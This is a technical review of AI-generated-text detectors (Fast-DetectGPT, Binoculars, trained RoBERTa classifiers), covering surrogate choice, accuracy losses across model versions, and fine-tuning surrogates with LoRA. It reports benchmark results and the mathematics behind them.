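A surrogate with no adaptation to the target can therefore come close to perfect separation on unedited text. Binoculars differs from the other methods in both its formula and its surrogates, so the table can't show which of these explains its lead. The table also doesn't show how detection changes between versions of a model, because the first five targets wrote biomedical answers and the last three wrote scientific abstracts.

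Binoculars still outperforms Fast-DetectGPT on some later models. *DetectRL-X* (2026) includes text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max and reports F1 scores, which combine the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. With thresholds set on DeepSeek-V3's text, Binoculars scored higher on all four models. On the higher of two F1 measures, it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.54 for Fast-DetectGPT.

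### Separating mismatch from editing and subject

On *DetectRL*, accuracy is far lower, especially on text from Claude. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built this benchmark from abstracts, news, stories and reviews written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama-2-70B. They then disguised most of the texts, for example by paraphrasing them, substituting words or mixing in human sentences. They balanced the edits and subjects across the four models, so we can estimate how much of the low score on Claude's text comes from the edits and how much from the model that wrote it.

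| Machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All four models, unedited | 0.796 | 0.949 |
| All four models, mixed edits | 0.596 | 0.833 |
| Claude Instant only, mixed edits | 0.300 | 0.552 |

Editing lowers the average by 0.20 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.12 for Binoculars. Claude's text then scores a further 0.30 and 0.28 below the average for the four models. This split is rough, because Claude's unedited text has no separate result and the edits may have affected it more than the others' text. Still, most of the shortfall on Claude seems to come from the target model rather than the editing. Wu and colleagues attribute it to differences in data, architecture and training, which they could not check in a closed model. A RoBERTa classifier did separate Claude's texts from human ones almost perfectly, but it had trained on texts with the same kinds of edit and may have learned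 to recognise the edits.

Some edits reduce detection accuracy far more than others. Translating machine text into Chinese and back lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score to 0.178 and Binoculars' to 0.582, whereas a dedicated paraphrasing model left them at 0.751 and 0.966. A better surrogate would not necessarily recover this lost accuracy. After back-translation, many of the words are the translator's, and even the target's own probabilities may no longer fit them. The 2024 study with 11 open targets ran a similar test by paraphrasing machine-written news. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.960 to 0.855 with the targets' own probabilities and from 0.766 to 0.672 with a surrogate. The set of targets differed slightly, but paraphrasing lowered the score by about 0.10 in both cases, in addition to the loss from using a surrogate.

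The effect of subject is harder to isolate. On DetectRL, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.392 on news and 0.437 on abstracts, but 0.742 on stories and 0.770 on reviews. Wu and colleagues conclude that formal writing is harder to classify. But in tests by Bao and colleagues, the same detector with the same surrogates scored 0.991 on unedited ChatGPT news, so news is not difficult in itself. The low news score on DetectRL must depend partly on the edits, the prompts or the other targets.

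The clearest evidence that the surrogate matters comes from an experiment that changed only the scoring models and kept the texts the same. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran several detectors on DetectRL with small models from two newer families. The figures are averages over the four targets, with mixed edits.

| Detector | Surrogates used by Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
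|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.630 | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.686 |
| Binoculars | 0.833 | 0.804 | 0.921 |

Changing the surrogate moved the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.17, about as much as editing did on average. A surrogate that suits one detector can be a bad choice for another. The Llama model worked better for mean log-likelihood and Binoculars, while the Gemma model was marginally better for Fast-DetectGPT. In another part of the benchmark, which applies the edits to the human texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.896 with Gemma and only 0.608 with Llama, while Binoculars again did slightly better with Llama.

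### Choosing a surrogate in advance

Size is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate, but Mireshghallah and colleagues found a small advantage in using one from the target's own family or one with similar training data. On text from OPT-6.7B, the other OPT models scored between 0.87 and 0.89, GPT-Neo-125M scored 0.86, and a GPT-2 model of the same size scored 0.84. Unlike GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile.

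Liu and colleagues also see a family effect in their own detector, which compares a text's probability under a tuned model with its probability under the base version. The Gemma pair did best on PaLM 2, another Google model, with 0.887, and the Llama pair did best on Llama-2-70B, with 0.994. But the Llama pair averaged 0.972 over the four targets, so it must have scored at least 0.896 on PaLM 2, higher than the Gemma pair.

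Matching the target's tuning is a more promising rule. Falcon-7B-Instruct was far better than the base Falcon-7B in *kNNProxy*, and tuned surrogates generally did better in *RepreGuard* too, with exceptions that included the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best surrogate in that test. A more recent model is not a safe choice either. The 2024 study found all five detectors it tried performed poorly when Llama-3-8B scored news by GPT-4 Turbo.

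None of these rules is reliable enough to pick a surrogate without testing it. Bao and colleagues say the best choice for black-box detection is unclear, and *RepreGuard* recommends evaluating each candidate. A tuned surrogate is a reasonable first candidate for text from a chatbot, but the test has to use the intended detector and text from the suspected model on the relevant subject. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote an essay can test candidates only on text from the models they think likely.

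## What happens to detectors when the generating models are updated?

Testing a surrogate on the suspected model's text shows how well it works for one version of that model. Companies release new versions every few months, but a detector's surrogate stays the same until someone replaces it. Some updates hardly affect the detector's accuracy and others nearly destroy it, and the time since the last test doesn't reliably predict which will happen.

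### A fixed surrogate on successive versions

Zeng and colleagues kept GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate and ran Fast-DetectGPT on text from successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy changed erratically and mostly fell, dropping particularly sharply on GPT-3.5-1106, the November 2023 version. They conclude that a surrogate can become obsolete when a company updates its model.

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu et al., 2025) tested the same problem on 29 model versions, giving all versions of a model the same prompts. Each version wrote 150 texts in each of five categories: news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and peer reviews. Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J and GPT-Neo throughout. The table compares its average AUROC with that of RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a model that paraphrases text to evade it.

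| Target | Version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | November 2023 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | January 2024 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | April 2024 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | August 2024 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | November 2024 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3 (February 2024) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | 3.5 (June 2024) | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| | 3.5 (October 2024) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
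| Claude Haiku | 3 (March 2024) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| | 3.5 (October 2024) | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Chance could explain the small changes, since Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC moved by up to 0.012 when Yu and colleagues had three OpenAI models generate their texts a second time. The drop of 0.26 on Claude Haiku is far larger. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.46 on peer reviews and from 0.75 to 0.39 on social media posts, so more often than not the detector ranked human posts as more machine-like than Haiku's.

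RADAR lost only 0.02 on the same Haiku texts. The texts were still distinguishable from human writing, but their word choices were no longer especially predictable under GPT-J and GPT-Neo. On GPT-4 in November 2023, by contrast, RADAR lost 0.06 and Fast-DetectGPT did not decline. An update that severely weakens one detector can therefore have little effect on another.

Averages can also hide changes that matter to a particular user. Fast-DetectGPT's average for GPT-4 barely changed between June 2023 and April 2024, but its score on news fell from 0.93 to 0.83 while its score on social media posts rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Updates do not always make detection harder. On Alibaba's small Qwen models, the average rose from 0.80 for Qwen1.5 to 0.83 for Qwen2.5.

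Yu and colleagues suggest that an update can leave the surrogate less well matched to the target. This fits the Haiku result better than their other explanation, that detectors are overfitted to the model versions in popular benchmarks. Overfitting could affect trained classifiers, but Fast-DetectGPT is not trained on labelled examples, so it could overfit only through the researchers' choice of surrogates and settings.

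*WaveDetect* (Liu, Qin et al., 2026) ran more detectors on *EvoBench* and included versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Within a family, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC changed by at most 0.11 for Gemini, 0.10 for Claude Sonnet, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for GPT-4. For Binoculars, the largest changes were 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Binoculars was steadier and more accurate in all four families, but the families rank in the same order by size of change for both detectors. This suggests that some updates affect both detectors' scores, even though they use different surrogates.

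AUROC can understate these losses for a user who must avoid false accusations. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) measured the share of machine-written texts that Binoculars caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Stories | 99% | 40% | 27% | 30% |

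On academic writing, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.88 for GPT-4o, while the true positive rate fell from 62% to zero. Most of the loss came between these two models, and detection did not keep falling on every subject with later models. The pattern was similar for Claude. On academic writing, Binoculars detected 49% of texts by Claude 3 Opus, 11% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% by Claude 4 Sonnet. On stories, it detected 94%, 80% and 81%. David suggests that GPT-3.5 was closer than its successors to the Falcon models that Binoculars uses as surrogates, but did not test this. The figures for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are uncertain because David had at most 400 human texts per subject for them, so a 1% false positive rate allows at most four false positives.

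### Trained classifiers and 23 model versions

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tracked detection across 23 model versions dated between June 2023 and August 2026. Its main detectors are trained classifiers, which do not use a surrogate's probabilities. The results show how far a model's writing can shift between versions, but they do not measure surrogate mismatch.

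The human texts are abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Nakajima and Mizuno selected 4,000, divided equally among health, life, physical and social sciences. Twenty-three model versions (14 from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba) then rewrote every abstract by reducing it to bullet points and expanding these into a new abstract of up to 250 words. To stop the classifiers from relying on typography, the researchers converted features such as curved quotation marks to plain forms in all the texts.

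Each classifier was a copy of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 3,164 human abstracts and one machine rewrite of each. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts and tested it on rewrites of abstracts from 791 papers that were not in its training data. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the papers.

Classifiers trained on the version they had to detect caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. But a journal may receive text from a new model before anyone has collected training examples. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers only on the vendor's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, these classifiers caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. They caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026.

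Both collapses in detection persisted across variations of the experiment. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Allowing 5% false positives raised the original classifiers' detection rates to 57.9% and 14.0%, still far below normal. With two other rewriting prompts and a smaller set of abstracts, classifiers trained on past versions caught no more than 8% of GPT-5's rewrites and 16% of Muse-Glimmer's. Adding text from other vendors did not help with GPT-5 either. A classifier trained on all 11 versions that preceded GPT-5, from all three companies, caught 26.7% of its rewrites.

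Muse-Glimmer is the first open-weight model in a new family, while the earlier Meta versions in the study are all Llama models. The result therefore shows what can happen when a company changes its model line, which is a bigger step than a routine update. GPT-5, by contrast, continues a numbered series, and many users treat it as the next ChatGPT model.

### Older versions become hard to detect too

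Retraining a detector only on the newest version can make it miss text from older ones. Classifiers trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 models, which date from June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor, the classifier trained on the later version missed more than half of the earlier version's rewrites. The classifier trained on the earlier version missed more than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 of the pairs. Missing older versions matters because people keep using old models and old text stays in circulation.

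David found a similar but milder loss with RoBERTa classifiers. One trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's texts, while one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. With Claude, the gap was smaller, and the classifier trained on the older model did better. The one trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

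A classifier trained on one model's text can detect text from another company's model yet miss text from a later model by the same company. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, the classifier trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, from the same month. The classifier trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

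To explain this pattern, they compared the vocabulary of the versions. They counted how often each word appeared in a version's rewrites and turned the counts into a probability distribution. They then calculated the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between every two versions:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two word distributions, $M$ is their average, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 if both versions use each word with the same frequency and 1 if they share no words, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change it.

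Across the 253 pairs of versions, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.85 with detection averaged over the two directions, so classifiers carried over best between versions with similar vocabularies. The correlation was −0.92 within vendors and −0.74 between them, and it remained at −0.80 after adjusting for release date, vendor and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also had the vocabularies farthest from those of their vendors' earlier models.

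The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures. Models that choose different words may also build sentences differently, and RoBERTa can use both. The word-frequency classifier ignores word order, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary, and it failed at the same two versions.

### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also ran Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo-2.7B as both the sampling and scoring model, and Binoculars, with its usual Falcon pair. Neither detector was trained on the abstracts, and both missed more than two-thirds of each version's rewrites. The table compares them with the classifiers trained on the vendor's earlier versions, all at a false positive rate of 1%.

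| Target | Classifier trained on earlier versions | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.2% | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 | 94.7% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | at least 85.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.5% | 5.3% | 0.8% |

The median across all 23 versions was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. The strict threshold only partly explains these low figures, since the median AUROCs were just 0.65 and 0.67.

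Updates cannot be the main reason for these low figures. Each detector caught 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest version, less than for most later versions. The task itself is hard for these methods because the rewrites keep the content of a human abstract and technical subjects leave little choice of words. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, set explicitly or left as the default, and surrogate-based scores work better on text generated at lower temperatures.

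Results still differed between model versions. From Llama 4 Maverick to Muse-Glimmer, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 20.2% to 1.0%, and the trained classifier failed at the same update. From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 17.9% to 1.2%, but the classifier trained on earlier Qwen versions still worked. As with Claude Haiku in *EvoBench*, the two kinds of detector did not always fail at the same update.

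### Covering every version at once

If old and new versions of a model are both in use, a journal might try to detect text from all of them together. Nakajima and Mizuno tested two ways to do this with trained classifiers.

One method runs all 23 single-version classifiers and flags an abstract if any of them does. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each classifier alone falsely flags 1%, but the combined rate is higher because only some of their errors overlap. The combined rate would be about 21% if their errors were independent and 1% if they were identical.

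The other method trains one classifier on a mixture of text from all 23 versions. The classifier flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its training set was the same size as for the other classifiers, so it included only about 140 rewrites by each version. But a classifier trained on all the available rewrites still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's.

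A compromise is to run the 23 classifiers with a single, stricter threshold for the whole group. False flags fell to 1.1%, while the group missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Muse-Glimmer may be hard to detect partly because it changes the original text less, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Its rewrites kept an average of 90% of the numbers in the human abstracts, the highest share of any version, and tied with Qwen2.5's for the greatest similarity in meaning. The mixed classifier missed Qwen2.5's rewrites second most often, at 8.8%. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97.4% of its rewrites, so they contained a usable signal, but that signal was harder to learn alongside those of 22 other versions.

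### Evidence that detectors can last

Earlier tests gave more reassuring results. *M4* (2023), a benchmark covering several models and languages, compares answers ChatGPT gave to the same prompts in March and September 2023. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, was trained to detect the March answers and still classified the September ones effectively.

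This is good evidence that six months need not harm a detector, but it covers only one model, one kind of text and one trained classifier. The test also ended two months before GPT-3.5-1106 was released, the version on which Zeng and colleagues saw the sharp drop with a fixed surrogate. The result agrees with Nakajima and Mizuno's finding that most new versions remain detectable by classifiers trained on their predecessors.

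*EvoBench* reports a similar result for a classifier called Text Fluoroscopy, which Yu and colleagues retrained on text from the first version of a model family and tested on later versions. Retraining raised its AUROC from 0.812 to 0.863 on the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but only from 0.791 to 0.804 on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They recommend training on a family's first version to avoid frequent retraining. This may work while a family changes gradually, but Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

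Results for the commercial detector Pangram also conflict. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that its accuracy was stable across models. Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2, the default in September 2026, on 400 rewrites by each of their 23 model versions. They used a lenient standard, counting a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts.

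The two studies may both be right. A test from 2025 could not include the models of 2026, and a detector can be stable across the models available when its developers train it but fail on a later one. Pangram's success with GPT-5 fits this explanation, because the company had had about a year to collect GPT-5 text, but its training data is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm it. The kind of text also affects the result. Across all versions, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

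NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one track in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Based on Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, such a screen would rarely flag authors who hadn't used AI, but its chance of catching those who had would depend heavily on which model they used.

### Why accuracy falls in jumps

The evidence doesn't suggest that detectors lose accuracy steadily with age, so a user can't retest one once a year and count on a modest loss. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier trained on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. But classifiers trained on GPT-4.1 and its predecessors missed nearly three-quarters of rewrites by GPT-5, which came out less than four months after GPT-4.1. Pangram's misses had no significant correlation with release date.

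A dated version of a model stays the same after its release, so its text changes when users move to a new version, or when the company replaces the model behind a name such as "latest". The size of the change depends on what the company did to the model. A new architecture is not necessarily a problem, since detection stayed above 94% after Alibaba moved to the Qwen3 architecture and after Meta changed its design for Llama 4. New instruction or preference tuning is a plausible cause of the larger shifts because it mainly alters style, but outsiders cannot check this for closed models.

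The formula for the gap between machine and human scores shows why a big change in the model need not mean a big change in a surrogate's accuracy. Human word choice $h$ and the surrogate $s$ stay fixed, so an update changes the gap at a given position by

$$G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{old}} = \sum_v \big(q_{\text{new}}(v) - q_{\text{old}}(v)\big)\log s(v)$$

Moving probability between two tokens has no effect on the gap if the surrogate assigns them equal probability, but moving it towards tokens to which the surrogate assigns low probability reduces the gap.

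In the earlier three-token example, people choose A, B and C with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the surrogate assigns them (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). For comparison, a simple classifier trained on the original version would score each token by $\log(q_{\text{old}}/h)$, which is similar in principle to Nakajima and Mizuno's word-frequency classifier.

| Target version | Probabilities of A, B and C | Gap with the surrogate | Gap with the trained classifier |
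|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Now prefers B to A | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Uses C instead of B slightly more often | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

When half of the target's probability moves from A to B, the surrogate's gap stays the same because the surrogate rates A and B equally. The trained classifier's gap slightly reverses because it treats A as a sign of machine text. When a tenth of the target's probability moves from B to C, the classifier's gap shrinks only a little, but the surrogate's gap halves. This is one way two detectors can fail at different updates, as Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR did.

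A strict threshold can make the loss look even more sudden. Suppose human scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Machine scores have the same standard deviation, and their mean is 5 for the original version of the model.

| Mean machine score | Share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 9% |

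The mean falls by the same amount each time, but the first step lowers detection by about 4 percentage points and the third lowers it by 38. A detector with near-perfect results can therefore lose little after one update but end up much closer to failure, so that the next update of the same size lowers its results far more. This can't fully explain the collapses on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, because their vocabularies also changed more than usual.

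Users therefore have to retest a detector on both old and new versions after each release. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest measuring how far a new version's vocabulary is from its predecessors' as an early warning, since this requires only a sample of its text. However, they established the link between this distance and detector performance for trained classifiers, not for surrogate-based detectors. With Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, even when the surrogate has been fine-tuned on one version, running the detector on the new text is safer, because a small change in vocabulary may be enough to weaken its score.

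## How is a surrogate fine-tuned on the target model's text?

The owner of a closed model doesn't reveal its probabilities, but anyone can buy its text and use it to train an open model as a surrogate. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of new material. If the target model generated that material, the surrogate's next-token probabilities should move closer to the target's. This is called *distribution alignment*. The main example in AI-text detection is DALD (Distribution-Aligned LLMs Detection), which Zeng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

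Researchers collect responses from the target model, train an open model to predict them, and use the trained model as the surrogate in an existing detector. In the main experiments, the surrogate was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Detection improved for all three targets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### Collecting prompts and responses

Zeng and colleagues trained each surrogate on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs of prompts and responses. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they took the pairs from *WildChat*, a public collection of real conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving users free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's API in return for permission to publish their chats. The version they describe has about 1.04 million timestamped conversations, held between April 2023 and the end of April 2024.

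Zeng and colleagues report sending WildChat prompts to Claude 3 Opus through its API. But their appendix labels its sample of the Claude text used for training "Claude-3-Opus-Instruct-15K", which sounds like a ready-made dataset, so it is unclear where the text came from.

None of the training pairs includes a human answer for comparison. Unlike a trained classifier, the surrogate only learns to predict the target's text, and the detector's formula does the rest. People wrote the prompts, but the training doesn't teach the surrogate to predict those. (A little human writing probably gets in anyway. When a user asks a chatbot to proofread a letter, most of the response is the user's own letter.)

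### Training on the responses

The training program joins each prompt $P$ to its response $x$ and adjusts the surrogate's trainable parameters $\Theta$ to make the response as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \sum_{(P,\,x)}\ \sum_{l}\ \log s_{\Theta}(x_l \mid P,\, x_{<l})$$

Here $x_l$ is the response token at position $l$, and $x_{<l}$ denotes the response tokens before it. The prompt serves as context, but its tokens are left out of the sum, which is called masking. For one question about Theseus in Plutarch, for example, training raises the probability that an answer starts with "Theseus is a legendary hero", but not the probability of the question itself.

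This is the standard procedure for instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, also with WildChat, to turn Llama-2-7B into a working chatbot called WildLlama. DALD's surrogate is therefore also a small chatbot, and some of its advantage could come from that rather than from resembling a particular target.

Zeng and colleagues limited training texts to 512 tokens for the OpenAI models and 2,048 for Claude. WildChat's user messages average 296 tokens and its responses 441, so the shorter limit must have cut many examples short. The truncation probably did little harm, because the test prompts asked for only about 50 or 150 words.

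A more serious difference between training and use is that the surrogate learns to predict the target's reply to a given prompt, but the detector uses it to score text without the prompt that produced it.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning would change all of Llama-2-7B's parameters. Zeng and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed to make fine-tuning cheaper. Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

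$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the change. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the surrogate is identical to the original model before the first update. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task requires only low-rank changes, and found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models.

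Zeng and colleagues set the rank to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32, so the product $BA$ is multiplied by 2. A typical square matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, whereas its $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072. Adapters on seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers add about 40 million trainable parameters, 0.6% of the total.

The seven matrices include the attention weights, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends adapting both kinds, because attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters.

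DALD used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, of $10^{-4}$. Zhao and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to train WildLlama, apparently by full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines advise a rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so DALD's rate is, if anything, low. DALD's training took less than ten minutes on four A6000s, which are high-end workstation graphics cards. Zeng and colleagues did not tune the settings carefully and expect that doing so would improve the results.

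After training, a user can permanently add the scaled product to $W_0$, so the tuned surrogate runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the user can store the adapters separately. At two bytes per parameter, they take about 80 megabytes, compared with more than 13 gigabytes for the whole model. A journal could therefore keep one copy of Llama-2-7B and a small adapter for each version of the target model it wants to detect.

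*kNNProxy* criticises DALD for the amount of computation fine-tuning requires and for typically needing a separately tuned surrogate for each subject. Fine-tuning takes only ten minutes on four GPUs, though it must be repeated for every new target model. The second criticism doesn't fit DALD's original experiments, which used the same general chat data for fine-tuning whether the test text was news, stories or biomedical answers. Zeng and colleagues did train separately for German, on 1,000 German responses by GPT-4.

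### Using the tuned surrogate in a detector

In Fast-DetectGPT, the tuned model replaces GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model, and the formula for the curvature score stays the same. The sampling model can differ from the scoring model. *kNNProxy* tested DALD with the tuned Llama-2-7B as the scoring model and an untuned copy as the sampling model.

Zeng and colleagues also used tuned surrogates in DetectGPT and DNA-GPT. DNA-GPT cuts off the end of a passage, has a model write new endings, and measures how much they overlap with the original. The three detectors use the surrogate differently, but all work better when its predictions match the target's more closely.

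### Why sampled text can stand in for logits

The target's text doesn't include the probabilities behind it, but its word choices are draws from those probabilities. Suppose that in some context the target draws the next token from the distribution $q$ and the surrogate predicts $s$. The loss for a single token is $-\log s(x_l)$, which requires only the token itself. Its average over many draws is the cross-entropy:

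$$CE(q,s) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,s)$$

Fine-tuning can't change the target's entropy $H(q)$, so it can lower the average loss only by reducing the divergence $D(q\,\|\,s)$, and the loss is lowest when $s = q$. With unlimited text, a surrogate that could fit the target perfectly would recover the target's probabilities from the text alone.

The individual updates work the same way. After each token, training raises that token's logit in proportion to $1 - s(v)$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. Averaged over the target's choices, the push on token $v$ is proportional to $q(v) - s(v)$. In the earlier three-token example, with the surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), this gives:

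| Token | Target $q$ | Surrogate $s$ | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The surrogate's average loss starts at 0.99 nats and can fall to 0.80, the target's entropy. The training updates shrink as the surrogate's distribution approaches the target's, and they average zero once the two match.

In real text, long contexts almost never recur. Five thousand responses of average length contain about 2.2 million tokens, but most of the contexts occur only once and so provide a single draw from $q$. The surrogate can't estimate each distribution separately from so little data. It has to learn patterns that apply across many contexts, such as how the target opens an answer or which connecting words it uses most often.

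The text also reflects the settings used to generate it, in addition to the target's logits. If the provider or user set a low temperature, the surrogate learns the sharpened probabilities, and a hidden system prompt would also affect what it learns. This can help detection if the suspect essays come from similar settings.

### The theorem

Zeng and colleagues add a theorem about Fast-DetectGPT's score $d$, for the case where one model does both the sampling and the scoring. Let $\Delta$ be the minimum amount by which the target's text outscores human text when the target does the scoring. The theorem says that after training on enough examples, with high probability,

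$$\big|d(X, \text{surrogate}) - d(X, \text{target})\big| \le \Delta/3$$

for a text $X$. At worst, a machine text's score falls by $\Delta/3$ and a human text's rises by $\Delta/3$. At least a third of the gap would survive, and the surrogate would still rank the two texts correctly.

The proof assumes that fine-tuning reduces the divergence to a small value $\varepsilon$ at almost every position of almost every text, and that the number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance $T$ between the two models' distributions to at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$.

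The remaining steps use $T$ to limit the change in each part of the numerator, $\log p(x) - \mu$. For $\log p(x)$, the limit is $T/C$ per token, where $C$ is the smallest probability given to any token in the text. When a single model does both jobs, $\mu$ is the negative of its entropy summed over the positions, so a limit on the difference between two entropies is enough. Zeng and colleagues take one from Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*:

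$$|H(q) - H(s)| \le T\log(W-1) + h(T)$$

$W$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $h(T) = -T\log T - (1-T)\log(1-T)$.

### Weak points in the proof

The theorem assumes that fine-tuning succeeds almost everywhere, which is already most of what it is supposed to show. Zeng and colleagues concede that they are "taking quite a liberty" for the sake of demonstration, and expect the assumption to hold approximately in practice. But a 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters may be unable to get arbitrarily close to GPT-4, however much text it trains on. The proof also uses a single vocabulary for both models, whereas GPT-4 and Llama-2 split text into different tokens.

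Even if fine-tuning made the surrogate match the target on the target's responses, the theorem would still require the two models to agree on human text. Human writing creates contexts that rarely occur in the target's writing, so the training data contains little information about how the target would continue them. The missing prompt causes a similar problem, because the assumption covers responses that follow their prompts, and a detector has to work without the prompts.

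The limit on $\log p(x)$ is almost useless because it involves dividing by the smallest probability. If $T$ is 0.1 and the least likely token has a probability of 0.001, the limit for each token is 100 nats. Zeng and colleagues say the smallest probability should be reasonably large for both human and machine text. But detectors work because people choose improbable words, and *kNNProxy* found that machine text often contains extremely improbable tokens too.

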